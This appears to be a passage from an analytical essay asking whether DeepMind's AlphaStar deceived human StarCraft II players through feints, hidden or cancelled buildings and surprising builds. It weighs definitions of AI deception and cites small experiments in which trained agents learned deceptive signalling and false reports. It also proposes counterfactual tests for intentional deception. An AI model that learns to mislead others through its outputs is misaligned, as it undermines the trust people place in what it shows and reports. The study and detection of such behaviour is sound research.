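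Exploiters might have exposed such weaknesses more thoroughly if DeepMind had given them particular openings to try. Huang, Wu and colleagues later reported in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that exploiters with assigned goals were much better at spotting weaknesses than those without.

There is less evidence from games against people. The mistakes that AI Impacts found in suspected ladder games do not depend on a hidden building, and in the live game MaNa's Immortals were visible whenever they attacked. AlphaStar was known to be weak at scouting, so a well-hidden building could plausibly have worked against it, but strong early defence or a habit of building detectors could have made up for the weak scouting.

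### Surprise from the test conditions

TLO and MaNa had reason to be surprised regardless of what AlphaStar did in a game. AI Impacts counts 11 agents over the 11 games, so neither player met the same one twice. DeepMind drew the December agents without replacement from what it calls the Nash distribution of the league, the mixture of agents that is hardest for opponents to exploit.

TLO faced a different AlphaStar agent in each game, but he may not have known this. Knowing it could have helped him, just as a rock-paper-scissors opponent who never repeats a throw is easier to beat once you know his rule. A viewer who questioned TLO after the broadcast assumed he had not known, and his answer left the point open. If he was unaware, what he learned in one game could have misled him in the next. COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros* reports that he had watched footage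 of AlphaStar and felt "extremely confident", but that the changing strategies then left him unable to read it.

TLO gave a similar account. He said he had known nothing about the opponent, not even roughly how strong it was. He had practised Protoss against Protoss for the match, but mostly against standard build orders, and he said his inexperience showed when AlphaStar played in a way he had never encountered. He did not say that AlphaStar had hidden anything from him.

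MaNa described how AlphaStar's buildings could mislead him even when they weren't hidden. Early in a game he saw many Gateways, the buildings that produce basic soldiers, and little or no technology. Against a human this usually means that an all-out attack is coming, and he was "very afraid of losing in the next minute", so he defended too heavily and neglected his economy. But he found that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept an economy to fall back on.

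He thought AlphaStar's biggest advantage in those few games was his lack of information about it. But when asked whether it had won through decisions or mechanics, he chose mechanics. Both answers can be true, since an opponent who defends too much against an attack that never comes is also easier to beat in actual fights.

Some of the agents' strange play came from their extra objectives. Vinyals said that the agent that favored Disruptors received a reward of 1 for a win and 2 for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor. An experienced player looking for the Disruptors' purpose in the game would not have found it.

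Engadget reports that the professionals were also playing an older version of StarCraft II. MaNa said a patch released after BlizzCon, held the month before the matches, had changed scouting in games between two Protoss players. Playing the older version may have made it a little harder for the professionals to rely on their current habits, though both had played it for longer than the new one.

Vanessa Volz's remark to Rock Paper Shotgun about "out-surprising" also concerns unfamiliar strategies rather than hidden ones, since AlphaStar's extra Stalkers and workers were in plain view. Her point agrees with what TLO and MaNa said about their own games. It does not by itself count against AlphaStar's ability, because an unfamiliar strategy still has to be good enough to win once the opponent hesitates.

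Human professionals also change openings between games and hide their plans, but their opponents can watch years of their matches beforehand. AlphaStar's agents had not studied TLO or MaNa individually, but their training began with a large collection of human games, from which they learned how people tend to play. Neither player had comparable information about AlphaStar.

The ladder tests removed much of this advantage. The anonymous accounts still kept opponents from preparing, but Vinyals and colleagues point out that humans on Battle.net often use anonymous names too, and AlphaStar was not told whom it was playing. Losing to an odd opening from an unknown account was fairly normal on the ladder.

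TLO also noticed more diverse strategies soon after DeepMind limited the agents' actions. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate", often with one favoured unit and a single perfectly executed attack that ended the game. Hidden builds, like feints, are more useful to agents with less of an advantage in control, so the ladder replays are a better place to look for them than most of the December games.

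## Deception: whether AlphaStar's play meets the definitions

Whether AlphaStar deceived its opponents depends on what counts as deception, which researchers often leave undefined. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. The definitions that researchers and philosophers do give differ mainly over intention. Some require a deceiver who means to mislead, while others require only behaviour that regularly misleads. Replays show AlphaStar's commands but not the reasons for them, so its play is more likely to meet a definition that leaves intention out.

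### Definitions without intention

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. They leave out intention because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. Instead, they look for a pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs and makes sense as a way of promoting some outcome, such as winning a game.

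They also suggest asking whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. For StarCraft, this question reintroduces intention. When a human player sends four Stalkers north and attacks in the south, viewers call it a feint because they assume he wanted to draw the defenders away. If he said afterwards that he had changed his mind, they would stop calling it one.

Chen and colleagues base their definition on research into animal signals. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver's response helps or could help the sender, the response is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own. They say this avoids attributing intention to the system. But the last condition assumes that the sender has beliefs, which is hard to check for a network that only issues orders to units.

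*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. It excludes behaviour that merely surprises people, which would rule out much of what unsettled TLO and MaNa. Applying the definition to AlphaStar would mean looking inside the network, for instance for signs that its internal representations predicted the northern Stalkers would turn back while it was ordering them forward. The *Nature* paper contains no such analysis.

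### Definitions that require intention

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception does not need words. Mahon uses Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though he were going on holiday in order to catch a thief. Troop movements can therefore deceive too, but only if they succeed in causing a false belief, so a feint that the opponent ignores is only an attempt at deception.

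The definition requires intention because otherwise a mere appearance would count as deception, as when a white object looks red in a certain light. Many philosophers therefore say that someone who causes a false belief by accident misleads rather than deceives. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold that deception can be unintentional.

Chisholm and Feehan also count it as deception to keep someone from learning the truth, for example by hiding part of a newspaper from them. Mahon points out that one can call this keeping a person in ignorance rather than deceiving them. A hidden build can do this. If AlphaStar puts a Dark Shrine in a far corner and the opponent never wonders about it, the opponent is ignorant but not mistaken. But an opponent who scouts the main base, finds no Dark Shrine and concludes that none exists has a false belief.

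Cancelling a building after a scout has seen it is closer to ordinary deception. The opponent's belief is true when he forms it and becomes false when the building disappears, but he keeps it because the game still shows him the old snapshot. Several definitions that Mahon discusses include causing someone to keep a false belief.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, still require intention but define it by what an agent would do if circumstances were different. They take their definitions from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward and three co-authors, and illustrate them with a small war game.

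One player, the signaller, is strong nine times in ten and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The other player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits it only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points if it is not attacked. It also earns 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, so the other player attacks and the signaller earns only 1. If it defends, the other player assumes it is strong and stays away, and the signaller earns 2. The signaller's best policy is therefore always to defend.

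Sahbane and colleagues say that the other player believes the signaller is strong if that player acts as it would after seeing that the signaller was strong, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was not. To test the signaller's intention, they suppose that the other player will certainly not attack. A weak signaller would then retreat and earn 3 instead of defending and earning 2, so it must have been defending to prevent the attack. It deceives the other player because it intentionally causes that player's decision, and the player holds a false belief that the signaller does not share.

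The same reasoning applies to the invented feint. If the defenders were certain to be in the north anyway, an agent that had been feinting would keep all twelve Stalkers together to attack the southern base. If the agent still sent four of them north, it must have had another reason for doing so.

### The argument, premise by premise

Neither survey that credits AlphaStar with feinting sets out an argument that its play was deceptive. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the argument would need four premises:

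1. AlphaStar made moves that suggested something false about its plans.
2. Its opponents formed false beliefs because of these moves.
3. This happened regularly, not just by accident.
4. AlphaStar made the moves because they helped it win.

Premise 1 is almost certainly true, because in hundreds of games some of AlphaStar's visible moves must have pointed to a plan that it did not carry out. But the same is true of a beginner who marches towards a base, panics and retreats.

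#### Did opponents form false beliefs?

The best-documented false belief has nothing to do with a feint. MaNa took AlphaStar's many Gateways as a sign of an all-out attack and defended too heavily. He has described this himself, and it helped AlphaStar. The definitions still disagree over whether AlphaStar deceived him:

| Account | Did the Gateways deceive MaNa? |
|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Only if the agents regularly misled opponents this way and it served as a means of winning |
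| Chen and colleagues | Unclear: his response was reasonable and helped AlphaStar, but AlphaStar may have had no belief that conflicted with his |
| Traditional definition | Only if the agent meant him to expect an attack |
| Chisholm and Feehan | Yes, because causing the false belief is enough |
| Sahbane and colleagues | Only if the agent would have built fewer Gateways had MaNa been certain to defend too heavily anyway |

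AlphaStar probably built the Gateways just to produce the Stalkers it used so well. Its rivals in the league had faced many such armies, so they were unlikely to misread the buildings as MaNa did. He misread them because he applied what he knew about human players to an opponent that was not human.

There is no statement like MaNa's for other games. Vinyals and colleagues report ratings, results and speeds from Battle.net, but no measure of what opponents believed. Park and colleagues write that false beliefs caused by AI systems are "easily observed". That may be true when a chatbot's user repeats its mistake, but a StarCraft player moves his army without saying what he believes.

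An army's movement is ambiguous evidence, so a defender might think there is a 50% chance that the northern attack is real and go there because losing the northern base would be worse. If the attack is a feint, his estimate of the odds was still correct. Similarly, the player in the war game correctly gives a 90% chance that the signaller is strong after seeing it defend. Sahbane and colleagues nevertheless count this as a false belief whenever the signaller is weak, because they define belief by how the player acts. On a stricter view, which depends on what the defender expected, a feint can win a game without deceiving anyone.

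Researchers could measure these beliefs with the existing replays. They could show strong players a ladder game from the defender's side, stop it when a group of AlphaStar's units comes into view, and ask where the main attack will come and how sure they are. If the viewers misjudged AlphaStar's attacks more often than human players' attacks, and were confident when they did, this would support premise 2. The viewers would know less than a player in the middle of the game, so the experiment would only be an approximation.

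#### Did it happen regularly?

Nobody has published a count of AlphaStar's feints, so there is no direct evidence for premise 3. Chen and colleagues describe what such evidence would look like in a passage on how to tell deception from a language model's ordinary errors. A strategic signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender. It recurs in similar situations, strengthens over time, and changes what the receiver believes and does, which researchers can measure with controlled interventions. Their passage about AlphaStar's feints offers none of this evidence.

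The ladder replays could provide some evidence, because DeepMind published games from three stages of training. A viewer could count how often a small group approaches a base and turns back while the main army attacks elsewhere. If this became more common with each stage, league training probably encouraged it. If the supervised agent did it just as often, AlphaStar probably learned it from human play.

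A weakness of the comparison is that the later agents had higher ratings and so met stronger opponents, who scout more and react to more of what they see. These agents might have turned back more often only because they met prepared defences more often. Counting the same moves by the human players in those games would help to separate the two explanations.

### Did AlphaStar make the moves because they helped it win?

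Part of premise 4 is trivially true in StarCraft. Park and colleagues require the deceiver to pursue an outcome other than telling the truth, and nobody plays StarCraft to inform an opponent. The substantive question is whether AlphaStar's play included misleading moves because of their effect on opponents.

There is a good theoretical case that they did, because training on wins alone can favour a diversion if defenders fall for it often enough, as in the invented example of the twelve Stalkers.

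Sahbane and colleagues show this happening on a small scale. Without a safeguard, their agents learned the deceptive policy both in the war game and in a second game. In the second game, the signaller observes one of three numbers and reports a number to a player, who then bets on which number it was. The signaller usually profits when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it would profit more from a particular wrong bet. It learned to report falsely only then, and the other player still did best by trusting its reports. For the same reason, a StarCraft player whose attacks are mostly real can deceive an opponent with an occasional feint.

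The case is stronger under functionalism, the view, popular among philosophers of mind, that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what the system is made of. In an appendix, Park and colleagues quote Robert Stalnaker, for whom wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If AlphaStar sent Stalkers north exactly when this would draw defenders away, then on Stalnaker's view it would want the defenders to leave, much as a human player does. An intention to mislead would require little more than this pattern of behaviour, so AlphaStar could satisfy even the traditional definition.

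Not all functionalists would accept this. Park and colleagues note that representationalists such as Jerry Fodor also require internal states that have meaning and cause the behaviour. Nobody has established whether AlphaStar's network had such states representing its opponents' beliefs.

This case shows that AlphaStar could have learned to deceive, but is not evidence that it did. Sahbane and colleagues' games last one step, offer two or three choices and keep the other player's strategy fixed. AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ choices at each step of a game with thousands of steps, and its opponents were learning too. Even on the functionalist view, showing that AlphaStar deceived them would require observing that it sent Stalkers north when this drew defenders away and not otherwise.

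#### Moves copied from human players

Because AlphaStar learned from human games, a move that looks like a feint could be a copy of a human feint, made without regard to its effect.

Whether a copied feint counts as deception depends on the definition. Under the account of Sahbane and colleagues, an agent that copies a feint and would make the same move whatever the opponent did has no intention to mislead. Park and colleagues could still call it deceptive, since they count imitating text among the outcomes other than truth that an AI system may pursue. Their example is language models that repeat popular misconceptions because people wrote them down. A copied feint that regularly fooled opponents would be a similar case.

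Copying also explains only where a habit came from. AlphaStar played a great many games after the imitation stage, and a habit that made it lose games would have tended to fade, despite the penalty for departing from human play. A feint may therefore have lasted because it worked. But harmless habits also lasted, such as clearing small obstacles outside its base, so a move's survival is weak evidence that it was useful.

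#### Moves that depend on being seen

A player who feints should care whether anyone is watching, whereas a player who means to attack would usually prefer to arrive unseen.

The inputs that Vinyals and colleagues list for AlphaStar include a map of what it can see, but no field for what the opponent can see. This does not rule out feints, because human players also lack this information and work it out from the enemy units and buildings they can see or remember. The network could have learned to do the same, but the paper does not test whether it did.

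Vinyals remarked that agents sometimes cancelled buildings when the opponent scouted them. This is the only hint that AlphaStar's behaviour depended on being seen, and it does not cover troops.

#### Deception within the rules

Feints are a normal part of StarCraft, and the rules may make them fair, but they can still deceive players who expect them. A player can know that opponents often feint and still be wrong about where a particular attack is coming from. Because players expect feints, there is some reason not to call a feint a lie. Mahon describes the view of the philosopher Thomas Carson, who thinks that lying requires guaranteeing the truth of what one says. On this view, two cynical negotiators who both know that the other misstates his price are not lying. Deception requires no such guarantee, so a feint could deceive without being a lie.

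### A test

An experimenter could test whether a particular move depended on the opponent seeing it. They would vary what the opponent sees, keep everything else the same and check whether AlphaStar's choice changes.

The experiment must change something AlphaStar can observe. In the simplest version, the experimenter would secretly let the opponent see the whole map. AlphaStar would then receive the same observations as before, so its network would give every action the same probability whether or not it had learned to feint.

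Stalkers in StarCraft II can see farther than workers, so AlphaStar's Stalkers can see an enemy worker before it can see them. The experimenter could start from a ladder game in which a small group of Stalkers approached the northern base while the main army prepared to attack in the south. In one version, an enemy worker stands where it can see the group's route. In the other, it stands slightly further back, where only the Stalkers can see it. AlphaStar would need the same history of observations up to that point in both versions, because its memory affects what it does next.

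The network assigns probabilities to its possible actions, so the experimenter could compare these probabilities directly for the first order. A feint takes many orders, so the experimenter should also run each version many times to the end of the move. The experimenter should then repeat everything without a second group ready to attack in the south, because a diversion has no purpose unless it draws attention away from something else.

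| Explanation of the northern move | Effect of a watching worker when the southern attack is ready | Effect when there is no southern attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feint | The move becomes more likely | Little or none |
| Real attack | None, or the move becomes less likely | None, or the move becomes less likely |
| Fixed habit | None | None |

The worker could affect the result in other ways, for instance by drawing the Stalkers into a chase. Placing it only slightly further back in the second version should keep this effect almost the same. The experimenter would also need many positions, since the network might react to a peculiarity of any single one.

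Researchers should run the same test on the supervised agent. Human players probably feint more when they are being watched, and an agent could learn to do the same by imitation alone. If the supervised agent and the final agent reacted equally strongly to the worker, the habit would probably have come from human play. A stronger reaction in the final agent would suggest that league training had reinforced it.

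A negative result would be harder to interpret. An agent might have learned to send a diversion every time, without checking whether anyone is watching, because opponents usually notice. Some butterflies likewise frighten birds with wing markings that look like eyes, without checking whether a bird is looking. Chen and colleagues' approach, which has its roots in animal signalling, could still count such a diversion as deceptive.

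To find out whether a fixed diversion existed because of its effect on opponents, DeepMind would have to change the training. Sahbane and colleagues did this in the war game using path-specific objectives. They cut the link between the signaller's choice and the other player's decision during training, and the signaller learned to behave honestly. The equivalent in StarCraft would be to train agents against opponents that cannot react to small groups until those groups start shooting. If agents trained this way stopped sending diversions, the diversions had depended on misleading opponents. But the change would also make real raids much stronger, so the agents' play would differ in other ways.

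Such an experiment would take a lot of computing power at full scale. DeepMind trained the league's 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors. It would be more realistic to follow DeepMind's smaller experiments, which used one map and only Protoss against Protoss. Outsiders would have trouble running even the simpler test on AlphaStar, because the materials listed in the *Nature* paper include pseudocode, architecture details and replays, but not the trained networks.

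### Later agents that model their opponents

AlphaStar had no explicit model of its opponent, but some later StarCraft II agents have one. Huang, Wu and colleagues added such a model to their league training in 2023 so that their agents would respond better to the opponent's strategy during a game.

An agent can be excellent at modelling its opponent's strategy without ever modelling the opponent's beliefs. An agent that estimates that the opponent is building Dark Templars has learned to scout well. To plan a feint as a human does, it would also need to estimate what the opponent expects it to do next.

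Still, an explicit model would make the test easier to interpret. Researchers could check whether the agent's estimate of the opponent changed when the worker came within sight of the Stalkers, and whether that change affected the decision to send the Stalkers north. With AlphaStar, they could observe only the decision. It is unconfirmed whether Huang and colleagues, or researchers working on StarCraft II agents in 2025 and 2026, ran such a test.
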